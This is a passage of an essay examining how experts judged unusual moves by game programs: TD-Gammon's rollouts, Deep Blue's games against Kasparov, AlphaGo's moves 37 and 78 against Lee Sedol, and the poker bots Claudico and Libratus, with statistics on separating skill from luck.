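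*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Tesauro built at IBM. His earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from experts' games. He had reason to doubt that experts were a safe model, because over the previous twenty years they had abandoned many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously. TD-Gammon instead learned by playing against itself. For every legal move, its neural network estimates the average result from the resulting position, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate.

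After each move, a learning rule compares the network's new estimate with the previous one:

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here $w$ is the network's adjustable weights, $Y_t$ is its estimate at step $t$, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ measures how each weight affects the estimate at step $k$. Suppose the network values a position at +0.30 points and the next one at +0.10. The rule then adjusts the weights so that the first position gets a slightly lower value in future. It also corrects earlier estimates, but by less the further back they are. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, for example, each step back halves the correction. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Knowledge spreads backwards from finished games, as it does in building a tablebase, but the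 resulting values are only rough approximations.

The network started with random weights, and its first games sometimes lasted thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a version that was given only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made descriptions of useful features, and the resulting program played better than any before it.

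In matches against leading players, TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon was therefore close to the best humans in the early 1990s but not clearly above them, so being the stronger player overall does not explain the cases where its moves turned out better than the experts' choices.

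The best-known example concerns the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. For thirty years, nearly all experts had used the 1 to move a single checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, a play called slotting. The opponent often hits this checker, but otherwise the player can build a strong block. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to splitting, which uses the 1 to move one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992 Robertie published an article on the program that included its analysis of the two plays. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

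A second case comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two of these moves to hit an enemy checker and the other two to build a blocking point near his home area. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved of the play. TD-Gammon's play also hit the checker but used the other two moves to advance a pair of checkers at the back. Under traditional theory this had two faults, since it gave up a better defensive point and passed up a better blocking point. Yet TD-Gammon's analysis rated its play nearly a tenth of a point better than Sylvester's, and most experts came to accept it.

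Robertie thought that the program had found some new strategies that improved on top players' usual play. He expected version 2.1 to be the favourite over a long session because it never got tired or careless, but he also saw small errors in its endgames and in its decisions about doubling the stakes. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-ranked players, studied dozens of its games and wrote that its "positional judgment is far better than mine". He found it strongest in vague positions, where nobody could calculate the outcome, but thought a human could often calculate a better move in technical positions.

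### What a rollout proves

Rollouts decided these cases. To compare two moves, a computer plays the game to the end several thousand times after each one, with different dice. The move with the better average result counts as better. Woolsey used rollouts for all the difficult decisions he examined.

Averaging removes most of the luck. If the result of a single game has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the difference between the two moves' averages has a standard error of about 0.05 points after 1,296 games with each move, and about 0.02 points after 10,000. The longer rollout could therefore easily detect a gap of a tenth of a point, such as the one in Sylvester's position.

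Adding more games to a rollout doesn't help if the program misplays one kind of position. Suppose that move A is worth 0.10 points with perfect play and move B is worth 0.05. Move A leads to a back game, in which a player who is far behind in the race holds points deep in the opponent's home area and waits for a late chance to hit. If the program plays back games badly enough to lose 0.08 points on average, the rollout will put A at 0.02 and rank B higher. Running a million games would only make B's lead look more certain. A rollout shows which move does better when this program plays both sides, and that may not be the better move with perfect play.

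Tesauro acknowledges the problem but reports that it seemed minor in practice. Experts had found that even Expert Backgammon, a commercial program that did not play at expert level, usually gave reliable rollouts of ordinary positions, though it was less reliable on doubling. A likely reason is that many errors affect both candidate moves about equally and cancel out. Similarly, TD-Gammon's estimates are often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but it still tends to rank candidate moves correctly because they lead to similar positions with similar errors. The errors should cancel less when the two moves lead to very different kinds of game.

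These cases are also partly circular, because TD-Gammon carried out the rollouts that confirmed its own move choices. The rollouts were still more informative than its first estimates, since they used results from finished games, but a separate program of similar strength would have provided a more independent check. Experts' confidence in rollouts was also partly a matter of opinion. Exact tables can provide an outside check in some simplified endgames.

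### Which standard to trust

| Standard | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | the rules and a correct computation | covers few positions |
| Rollout | the program that plays both sides | inherits that program's errors |
| Stronger later engine | the engine's search and evaluation | may have the same blind spots as the program it checks |
| Game results | the rules and who won | luck and other moves hide the effect of any one move |

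An exact solution shows whether a move preserves the result, but it treats all moves that do so as equal. Anderson and colleagues point out that one drawing move may leave the opponent with a much harder task than another. A player who chooses the move that is easier to answer makes no error by the tablebase, but gives up a practical chance to win. The solution must also match the rules of the game being played, including the fifty-move rule if it applies.

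Rollouts come second because they reach real final results, but in a complicated position, a strong engine's careful analysis may be worth more than a weak engine's rollout. Analysts can also use rollouts in chess or Go by having engines play many games from the disputed position, as long as something makes the games vary.

A later engine that beats the program usually evaluates moves more accurately, though not every move, and engines without tablebases still miss some wins in solved endings. An engine with a different design and different training games is a better check than a newer version of the same program. Its evaluation is also stronger evidence when one move scores far above the others than when the scores are close.

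Game results don't depend on anyone's judgement, but they are very weak evidence about single moves. Suppose one move wins 52% of games and the alternative wins 50%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a professional. Each move would have to be played in about 5,000 games for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The first players who split their back checkers may have persuaded other experts to try it by succeeding in tournaments, but they played far too few games to show that slotting was wrong.

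## Deep Blue and AlphaGo: what experts said and what analysis later showed

Most stories about experts misjudging a machine's move come from two matches. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. The moves that people still discuss came much too early in their games to solve exactly, so to find out who was right we have to rely on later engines, experts' second thoughts and what the programs' makers disclosed.

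Both companies also cared how people would remember the matches. *Deep new* (2019) compares the two events and examines how IBM and Google DeepMind used them to tell a story about a new, deeper form of AI. Observers' comments from before they knew the result are therefore better evidence than their later ones.

### A random rook move

Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match. Deep Blue's position was already lost when its 44th move put a rook on a square where the rook did nothing to stop Kasparov's pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn, and IBM's team resigned.

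Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later explained the move to the statistician Nate Silver, who reported it in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. A bug had left the program unable to settle on a move, so a safety feature made it play one at random. Kasparov apparently never considered a bug. He and his assistants studied the more natural rook move, found that it also lost, and reportedly concluded that Deep Blue had foreseen that loss 20 or more moves ahead.

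The rook move probably did no harm, since the game was lost either way, but Kasparov explained it wrongly. His explanation would have been reasonable if the program had chosen the move. For that one turn, though, Deep Blue behaved much like RandomBlue, the imaginary player in Arbital's thought experiment that moves at random.

There is little evidence for the common claim that the random move unnerved Kasparov and so cost him the match. One commenter in *What was so great about Move 37*, a LessWrong forum discussion, cites it as a famous case of a random move having a psychological effect. Kasparov did lose the second game the next day, but that game itself gave him much better reasons to be impressed.

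### A resignation in a drawn position

In the second game, Deep Blue could have won two pawns with its queen. Kasparov expected a computer to take them, which would have given him a counterattack. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and moved a bishop to a central square, leaving Kasparov with almost no active moves.

Kasparov thought these moves were too good, and too human, for a computer. He asked to see the program's printouts and compared the game to Diego Maradona's "hand of God" goal at the 1986 World Cup, which Maradona had scored with his hand. He recognised that the moves were strong but was apparently wrong that a computer could not have found them. IBM later published the program's logs, and in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov wrote that he no longer believed IBM had cheated.

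Kasparov made a more serious mistake at the end of the game, when he resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move. By the next morning, his friends had found that he could have drawn by checking the white king forever with his queen (perpetual check). Deep Blue had allowed this on move 44 by putting its king on the wrong square.

Kasparov accepted a wrong move as right, probably in part because he assumed that a program that had just played so well would not overlook a draw. Humans could find the draw, as his friends did within a night, but he didn't look for long enough. With the other results unchanged, the extra half point would have tied the match.

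### Who was ahead in the first AlphaGo game

AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank (9-dan), commentated in English with Chris Garlock, the managing editor of a Go magazine.

Late in the first game, Redmond told viewers that it was still "very close". Chouard (2016), an editor at *Nature*, was sitting in a private room with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and recounts in *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* that Hassabis was frowning and shaking his head at that moment. His engineers could see AlphaGo's evaluation, which the public could not, and were sure it was winning. Lee resigned soon afterwards. Chouard writes that the public commentators remained unsure until just before the end.

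Redmond and the engineers did not necessarily disagree. Redmond was describing the score, while AlphaGo's evaluation estimated the chance of winning. If White leads by a point and a half with only a few small moves left, the score is very close but White is almost certain to win. But if the commentators could not tell who was ahead, as Chouard reports, this distinction does not fully explain their uncertainty.

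The same thing happened in the second game. Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had been confident from about the midpoint, while the professional commentators could not tell which side was ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal. Lee's resignations fit AlphaGo's evaluations in both games, but they don't show that the evaluations were right as early as the midpoint, because Lee may have made his decisive mistakes later.

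Experts did better with individual moves in the first game. AlphaGo's move 102, an invasion on the right side of the board, clearly shocked Lee, who took more than ten minutes to answer it. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal on the rest day after the second game that he had been expecting the move. He suspected that Lee had not considered it because Lee was not treating AlphaGo like a top human opponent. Redmond called AlphaGo's play in that game "plainly strong" but not original. Lee, who held the same rank as Redmond, was surprised by it and told reporters that he had not known AlphaGo could play "in such a perfect manner", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*.

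### Move 37: the first reactions

In the second game Lee had a white stone on the fourth line from the right edge. With move 37 AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, later explained in an interview that players learn from a young age to use it only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, reprints his account. The usual objection to playing on the fifth line is that it gives the opponent too much territory underneath.

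The most quoted reaction to move 37 is "I thought it was a mistake." *Move 37*, a web page about the game, attributes this line to Redmond, but Garlock probably said it. According to a reporter in Seoul, one of the English commentators, a very talented player himself, called the move very surprising, and the other chuckled and said he had thought it was a mistake. The description of the first commentator fits Redmond. *Move 37* also gives the wrong location for the move, placing it at K10, the centre of the board, when the game record has P10.

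Garlock, who made the remark, is a journalist, not a professional player. This matters because the remark is now used as evidence of what professionals thought. In a tenth-anniversary article, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that professional commentators had initially thought the move was a mistake.

Other accounts suggest that strong players doubted Move 37. A commenter on *What was so great about Move 37* who had watched the broadcast remembers Redmond placing the stone on his demonstration board and then moving it somewhere else, as if someone had entered it wrongly. Silver recalled that players suspected an error by the DeepMind employee who placed AlphaGo's stones. Conn (2016) wrote on the day of the game that many commentators had suspected errors in some of AlphaGo's surprising moves.

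The players' suspicion of the operator suggests that the move looked so odd that they doubted AlphaGo had chosen it, which is not quite the same as objecting to its choice. Once they learned that AlphaGo had chosen the move, they had to decide whether to trust their own impression or the program, which had won the day before.

Some reports of outright contempt are only hearsay. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread started by emeraldemon, one poster had read that the Chinese star Gu Li and other professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, but was not sure it was this one. Within hours of the move, an amateur replied that Takemiya, a 9-dan professional famous for building large areas in the centre, had played comparably high moves and would probably approve.

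Lee took nearly 15 minutes to answer the move, which shows that it surprised him or posed a difficult problem, but not that he thought it was bad. According to Motherboard, he said after the game that AlphaGo's moves had never seemed "unreasonable" to him. Go players are usually polite about an opponent who has just beaten them, so this may overstate his approval. Still, there is no sign that Lee, the best-qualified judge present, ever objected to the move.

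### How quickly people changed their minds

Fan Hui, the European champion, was probably the fastest to understand the move. He said that it seemed odd at first, and that after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. But AlphaGo had beaten him 5–0 the previous October, and he had since spent five months playing against it and advising its developers. He also gave this account when he already knew that AlphaGo had won, and people are not good at remembering how long a doubt lasted once they know the answer.

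Others needed longer. Marc Lanctot, a member of the AlphaGo team, watched from DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the moves. Lanctot wrote in an account for Dharna and colleagues that Baker was taken aback and said he would not expect to see such a move in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would unfold and trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. They seem to have assumed that the move had a justification, since they were looking for one.

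On the day of the game, Redmond praised the "great beauty" of AlphaGo's opening (Google, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, 2016). The next day he said that move 37 had really surprised him. He called the whole game exquisite but didn't say exactly what the move had achieved.

These people learned little about the move itself in the hours after AlphaGo played it. They saw AlphaGo win one game, in which 174 further moves also affected the result. Some may have come to understand the move, as Fan Hui said he did. Others may have deferred to the winner, but an observer who judges a move good because the player won will also approve of the winner's mistakes.

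### What the one-in-10,000 figure means

Redmond also reported that one of AlphaGo's programmers had checked its files and found that the move's probability was about one in 10,000. People sometimes take this to mean that AlphaGo nearly overlooked the move, or that only one player in 10,000 would have thought of it.

The figure came from AlphaGo's policy network. Chris Maddison, another member of the team, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the developers had trained this network to imitate human experts' preferences. The search could override these preferences when it found moves that led to better positions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, a research article on how people copy strategies from programs, describes the figure as AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move.

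A move with such a low probability needs a long search. Under the formula for AlphaGo Zero given earlier, with $c$ set to 1, an untried move has a bonus equal to its policy probability times the square root of the number of simulations so far. For a probability of one in 10,000, the bonus is 0.01 after 10,000 simulations and 0.1 after a million. The 2016 program used a similar rule with a different constant, so these numbers only show the scale. Redmond's description of the move as on the edge of AlphaGo's search seems about right.

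The figure is also less extreme than it sounds, because a Go position contains many unlikely moves. If a network gives each of 200 legal moves a one-in-10,000 chance of being played, the chance that a person plays one of them is 2%. A player who takes 100 turns in a game would then make such a move about twice per game, not once in 10,000 games. Most of these moves would be bad, so a good one is still remarkable.

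### What later engines make of move 37

The later program KataGo would play the same shoulder hit after first playing one other exchange of moves, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (December 2019). AI Sensei is a site that analyses Go games with engines.

According to a comment by KataGo's main developer on *What was so great about Move 37*, a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. Its evaluation of the position hardly changes when AlphaGo plays the move, or over the next two or three moves. The developer adds that both players had other options that were about as good, and that Lee's reply was fine. Another commenter says that KataGo ranks Lee's reply as the best available and AlphaGo's move as very good but not quite best.

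As far as anyone can tell, the move lost little or nothing, so those who thought it was a mistake were wrong. Those who call it a stroke of genius that won the game are probably wrong too. By the definition of move loss, it could not have gained anything, because a move can at best preserve the value of a position.

KataGo's 25% also changes the usual explanation of how a machine could find the move. AlphaGo needed search to find it because its policy had learned from people, but KataGo learned from its own games, and its policy suggests the move immediately. Its developer says the possible continuations are easy to see, and the difficult part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful 50 or 100 moves later. He thinks professionals in 2016 lacked this particular intuition, and that even now nobody could explain the move very well in words.

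KataGo's evaluation of move 37 should be fairly reliable, because the move was played in a calm position. KataGo's developer says that modern programs are at their best in calm positions with many reasonable moves, and at their worst in sharp fights where the result depends on one exact sequence. KataGo has the same basic design as AlphaGo, so it may share some of AlphaGo's weaknesses, although it did not learn from the same games. It can also lose to a human who is given a handicap. Lantz, in *Go Lives*, describes a 2026 exhibition in which the Korean professional Shin Jinseo beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start.

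### Did the move decide the game?

Ten years later, Google DeepMind called move 37 decisive. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun repeated the claim in its anniversary coverage, writing that people first thought the move was an error but it later proved to have settled the game. Silver had said much the same in his interview.

Three 9-dan players who commented at the time disagreed about where Lee went wrong, but none of them said that move 37 had beaten him. Redmond thought that Lee had good chances until the middle game, and that AlphaGo then built up an advantage after Lee played a few slack moves. Yoo Changhyuk of Korea, in Google's round-up, blamed mistakes Lee made late in the game when he was short of time. According to the forum thread, Kim saw almost no mistakes by Lee, at least up to about move 150. KataGo's nearly unchanged evaluation also counts against the claim that move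 37 beat Lee.

People probably came to describe the move as decisive because it was the most memorable moment of a game that AlphaGo won. Mair, Brooker and colleagues (2021) use the move to study this process in *Just what are we doing when we're describing AI*, examining the layers of commentary people added and the difficulties they had in describing it.

### Moves that gave up points

Late in the second game, AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. But the 8-dan professional An Younggil wrote that when AlphaGo plays a slack-looking move, perhaps we should see it as a "declaration of victory".

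Irpan (2016), a blogger, made the same argument about an endgame move that gave away points. Many commentators called it a mistake, but he called it consolidation, reasoning that AlphaGo would not have given away points it needed. He argued that people try to build a large lead because they know their estimates are unreliable, whereas a game program can rely on an exact measure of its own uncertainty.

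Irpan and An were probably right about the moves they discussed. AlphaGo counts only wins, not margins, and it won those games, so the points it gave up didn't matter. But Irpan's general argument assumes that AlphaGo's evaluation is correct, which is what an observer wants to find out. A program that wrongly evaluates its position as winning will give up points it needs, and a spectator can't tell the two cases apart. Irpan expected that AlphaGo might win the match 5–0, but it lost the fourth game after badly misevaluating its position.

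### Does move 78 work?

Lee had already lost the match by the fourth game. AlphaGo had a large area in the centre and a strong position. On move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between black stones in that area. AlphaGo answered badly, and Lee won the game.

On the day of the game, Redmond called the move "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win. Maddison reported that professionals had named it "God's Touch". AlphaGo's network had given it a probability of one in 10,000, the same round figure as for move 37. According to *Kyunghyang Shinmun*, people in Korea still called it a divine move in 2026.

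Redmond changed his mind within a day. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the Monday after the game, he had gone through the variations carefully and was convinced that the move did not work, though it had somehow provoked a fatal mistake from AlphaGo. He had discussed the key points with DeepMind's researchers on Sunday night and again at breakfast, and they were still trying to understand what had happened.

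Redmond's second verdict is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than for move 37. It is mainly one professional's analysis, done within a day of the game, though he had no obvious motive to understate the merits of the most popular move of the match. The position is also a sharp fight, the kind in which KataGo's developer considers engines least reliable. An engine's opinion would therefore settle the question only if it came with a concrete refutation that people could check.

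Even if AlphaGo had a good answer, Lee was not necessarily wrong to play the move. If he was already losing, no move could make the result worse, and the sensible choice was the one that made AlphaGo's task hardest. Lee's move did this extremely well, so it is fair to call it "brilliant" as a practical decision even if "it doesn't work".

The experts' first impression of this move was too generous. It looked sound to Redmond because he had just watched it succeed, and he changed his mind only after careful analysis. Experts first doubted move 37 and later admired it, but in both cases their opinions followed the result of the game.

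### AlphaGo's collapse

By the end of the day, Google's account of the game described AlphaGo's reply, move 79, as a mistake. People may have identified it partly with AlphaGo's help, because Hassabis was posting information from the program's evaluation on Twitter. He wrote that AlphaGo made the mistake at move 79, when it put its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate did not drop sharply until around move 87. AlphaGo therefore made about three more moves with an estimate that was far too high.

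AlphaGo then played a series of moves that looked bad to everyone. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the site Go Game Guru, described moves 87 to 101 as typical errors of programs that search in this way. Several made threats that Lee could easily answer, and they left AlphaGo worse off, so these were not subtle strategic choices that might pay off a hundred moves later.

Experts recognised these errors within the same game, while they had been unsure about move 37 for hours. One reason is that a strong player can check a bad threat by reading a few moves ahead to see the reply and what the threat loses. Refuting a shoulder hit on the fifth line, such as move 37, requires judging its influence on most of the board. How long experts take to judge a move depends at least as much on the kind of move as on how strange it looks.

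### Move 48 of the fifth game

In the last game AlphaGo again played a move that experts thought was wrong. After the game Redmond said that move 48 had looked like a mistake, similar to the one in the fourth game. He thought AlphaGo had played very well afterwards, and that it had been hard to tell at any point who was ahead. Lee resigned after 280 moves.

Google was more cautious in its summary, writing that the move had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one. That caution is understandable after move 37, but during the game Hassabis had written on Twitter that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early on because it did not know a standard tactical sequence.

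So Redmond's objection was probably correct, and the program's maker agreed with him before the result was known. AlphaGo's win doesn't change this, because the mistake may have been small enough to recover from, or Lee may have made larger ones later. If we judged the move by the result, as many people judged move 37, we would have to count Redmond's objection as mistaken.

### The verdicts side by side

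| Move | First verdict | How the verdict changed | Best current answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, game 1, rook move 44 | strange, then a sign of very deep search | Campbell's explanation appeared in 2012 | random move in a lost position |
| Deep Blue, game 2, moves 36 and 37 | too human for a computer | Kasparov withdrew his suspicion by 2017 | strong moves by the program |
| Deep Blue, game 2, king move 44 | Kasparov accepted it and resigned a move later | his friends found the draw by the next morning | an error that allowed a draw |
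| AlphaGo, game 1, move 102 | a shock to Lee, expected by Redmond | no known change | strong, according to Redmond |
| AlphaGo, game 2, move 37 | odd, a mistake or a misplaced stone | ten seconds for Fan Hui, hours for others | sound, but no better than some alternatives |
| AlphaGo, game 2, move 167 | a blatant mistake | An reinterpreted it after the game | probably gave up points without risking the win |
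| Lee, game 4, move 78 | brilliant | Redmond revised his view within a day | probably fails against the best reply |
| AlphaGo, game 4, move 79 | a mistake | no change | a mistake, as DeepMind confirmed |
| AlphaGo, game 5, move 48 | a mistake | Google suggested it might be creative | probably a mistake, as Hassabis said |

In four of these cases, experts or commentators objected to a move by AlphaGo. They were apparently wrong about moves 37 and 167 and right about moves 79 and 48. These cases don't show that experts' objections are right half of the time.

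### Why famous moves are a poor sample

The table contains five of the 517 moves AlphaGo made in the five games. People remembered these five because something dramatic happened. They are less likely to remember a move that an expert rightly criticised but that had little effect on the game, or a good move that an expert approved of, even though the second kind must be by far the most common.

The surviving stories are biased towards cases where the program was right and the experts were wrong. Suppose that commentators object to 40 of a program's moves during a match and are right about 30 of them. Journalists will write about the one or two mistaken objections that a spectacular win seemed to refute. Someone who reads only these articles will think that experts are hopeless at judging such moves, even though three quarters of the objections were correct.

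Missed errors are even harder to find this way, because nobody complained about them at the time. We know about Deep Blue's king move only because Kasparov resigned and his friends later examined the final position. If he had played on and lost, analysts might have taken much longer to notice the error. Some of the AlphaGo moves that commentators praised or passed over may well be similar errors.

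Recordings of the broadcasts still exist and would provide a better sample. A researcher could write down every verdict the professionals gave before they knew the result, including their approvals, and compare each one with the analysis of several later engines. The engines' average would probably be good enough for calm positions, but someone would have to check the critical lines by hand for sharp ones, such as the fight around move 78. This would show how often Redmond and his colleagues were right about ordinary moves, which we can't learn from the famous ones.

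## Poker, Diplomacy and video games: judging moves under chance and hidden information

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and a sound move can't turn a won position into a lost one. Poker players can make the right decision and lose because of the next card, or make a bad one and win. They also have to guess at cards they can't see. In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, each player's result depends heavily on what the other six decide.

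The best strategy in such games is often to choose among several moves at random, each with a set probability. If a poker player bets heavily only with strong cards, opponents will fold every time. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the poker program Libratus, point out that "the value of an action depends on the probability it is played". Someone who sees a single hand cannot observe that probability.

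### How many bluffs make a large bet right

*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes a simplified poker game that Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen had analysed. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to get a winning or a losing hand, and only she knows which she has. If she bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. If she checks (doesn't bet), the stronger hand takes the pot.

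Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and she bets 1,000. An opponent who calls risks 1,000 chips to win 1,100. If $q$ is the share of her bets that are bluffs, calling gains him on average

$$1100\,q - 1000\,(1-q)$$

which is zero when $q$ is 10/21. She should therefore make 10 bluffs for every 11 bets with a winning hand. The table gives her average winnings per hand, in chips.

| Losing hands she bluffs with | If the opponent always folds | If the opponent always calls | Worst case |
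|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 550 | 50 |
| half | 75 | 300 | 75 |
| 10 in 11 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| all | 100 | 50 | 50 |

With the right ratio of bluffs, she wins 95 chips on average whatever the opponent does, compared with 50 if she never bets. A bet of 100 chips, with its own best ratio, would guarantee an average of only 75. If she bluffs too often or too rarely, the large bet can be worth no more than checking.

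The opponent's best strategy is to call one time in 11. When he calls a bluff, she loses 1,000 chips trying to win 100. The bluff isn't a mistake, though it looks absurd, because bluffing and checking with a losing hand are both worth zero on average against this opponent, so neither has any move loss. A player who bluffs with every losing hand therefore never makes a bad move against him, but an opponent who notices the habit can call every time and cut her winnings from 95 to 50. The habit is hard to notice because a player who bluffs correctly will still bluff with 20 losing hands in a row about 15% of the time.

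### What professionals made of Claudico

In April and May 2015, four leading professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that Ganzfried helped to build. They played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each player started every hand with 20,000 chips, and the big blind, the larger of two compulsory opening bets, was 100 chips.

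Walters and Watts (2015) report in *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"* that the professionals were confident they would crush the program, Claudico. One of them, Dong Kim, called some of its plays "bizarre" in the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015). People usually bet half to three quarters of the pot, but Claudico sometimes bet a tenth of the pot or ten times the pot. Doug Polk, ranked first in the world on several players' lists, said that a person would not bet $19,000 to win a $700 pot. Spice and Watts (2015) report in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* that Claudico's own programmers were often just as puzzled by its plays.

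Claudico's name is Latin for "I limp". Limping means opening with a bet that only matches the big blind, and Phil Gordon called it "inevitably a losing play" in a popular strategy book. Claudico limped with nearly 10% of its hands. After talking to the players who had analysed these hands, Ganzfried concluded that the program seemed to have made money on them overall. That counts against Gordon's rule, but luck still affects the profit over several thousand hands, and raising might have earned more.

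Polk also had a more specific objection to the very large bets: Claudico bluffed with the wrong hands. If three of the shared cards are spades, a worthless hand with a low spade is better for bluffing than one without, because the opponent is slightly less likely to hold the two spades needed for a flush. Claudico treated all the weakest hands alike. Its developers came to agree with Polk during the match and removed the largest bets. Afterwards, Kim told Ganzfried that the players had analysed these bets and found that they had been profitable. Polk's objection and the players' finding could both be right, since even badly chosen bluffs can make money against people who are not used to such large bets.

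Some of Claudico's mistakes were much clearer. In one hand it folded an ace and a four after putting in about half its chips. It needed a 25% chance of winning to justify a call, and it had about 33% against its opponent's pair of nines. Claudico had prepared responses to only a limited set of bet sizes and had rounded the opponent's raise down, so it calculated as if it had put in about 7,000 chips instead of nearly 10,000. Polk reviewed the log files with Ganzfried and agreed that the fold would have been reasonable in the smaller pot. Anyone who knew the pot size could show by arithmetic that the fold was a mistake, regardless of who won the hand.

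The humans won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. The margin was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, and the university announced a "statistical tie". Polk doubted that the scientists would have called it a tie if they had been ahead. His doubt was reasonable, because a result just short of significance still favours the winner. Claudico was not superhuman, so the professionals who doubted its bets were not disagreeing with a stronger player.

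### Libratus and the very large bet

Its successor Libratus was much stronger. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days and beat each of them. Overall it won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 1.77 million chips. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002 if the hands are treated as independent, but they weren't quite independent because both sides adapted.

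Jimmy Chou admitted before the halfway point that the professionals had underestimated Libratus, according to Spice and Allen in *Libratus builds substantial lead in Brains vs. AI competition*. Jason Les, who had also played Claudico, told Card Player that he had thought they might well lose but had expected a much closer match.

Libratus prepared its basic strategy by playing against itself. After each simulated hand, it compared what each available action would have earned with the average for its current mixture of actions, then gave higher probability to the actions that would have earned more. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this process approaches an equilibrium, a strategy that loses nothing on average against any opponent if the players take turns in each position. During play, Libratus calculated a new response to the opponent's exact bet in the later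 stages of a hand. This largely removed the rounding problem that had hurt Claudico. In a small test game, it reduced a perfect opponent's average winnings from 1.47 big blinds per hand to 0.12.

Les said during the match that Libratus played better every day and seemed to adapt to individual opponents, though he couldn't be sure. He was partly right. Each night the program worked out responses to up to three of the bet sizes the humans had used most, but it mostly did not try to exploit individual players' habits.

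Like Claudico, Libratus made bets many times the size of the pot. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, Noam Brown recalls that strong players had long ignored such overbets because they associated them with bad players, who often bet everything for no good reason. That association was probably accurate, but in the simplified game a huge bet gains a great deal with the right number of bluffs and nothing with far too few or too many. Watching bad players overbet would therefore have taught strong players little about how well the bet can work.

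Brown also says that professionals left the match intending to overbet more, and that overbetting has become much more popular in high-stakes poker. He is not a neutral source, but the professionals did have unusually good evidence. He estimates that a player ordinarily sees the opponent's cards in about a third of hands. In this match, the professionals received a log of all Libratus's cards at the end of each day, so they could study which hands it had bluffed with.

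When an expert spent five minutes deciding whether to call, Brown took it as a sign that the program was playing well. If the program bluffs in the right proportion, calling and folding are equally good for its opponent, so the decision should be hard. But people also hesitate over a bet because it is unfamiliar.

### Separating skill from luck

The results of both matches imply a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand. Even a very large advantage of 10 big blinds per 100 hands would therefore be twice its standard error only after roughly 80,000 hands.

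Luck matters less when both sides play the same cards. In the Claudico match, two professionals in separate rooms played each deal against the program, with the hands swapped between rooms. In Ganzfried's example, one human holds two aces against the program's two kings and wins $5,000. If the human's partner loses $10,000 with the kings against the program's aces, the program has played the deal better.

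Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, go further by correcting each result for luck. Whenever chance intervenes, they take an estimate $u$ of what each possible outcome is worth and add

$$\mathbb{E}[u] - u(\text{what happened})$$

to the final result. Suppose that two players have bet everything, and one of them has an 80% chance of winning 1,000 chips and a 20% chance of losing 1,000. Her position is worth +600. If she loses, the correction is 600 − (−1,000), or +1,600, which brings her result to +600. If she wins, the correction is −400 and the result is again +600.

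Poor estimates do not bias the corrected results. If the analyst wrongly values the good card at +900 and the bad one at −700, the corrected results are +680 and +280, which still average 600 when weighted by their probabilities. The correction averages zero for any fixed estimate, so errors only leave more noise in the results. In a backgammon rollout, however, the program's errors can reverse the ranking of two moves.

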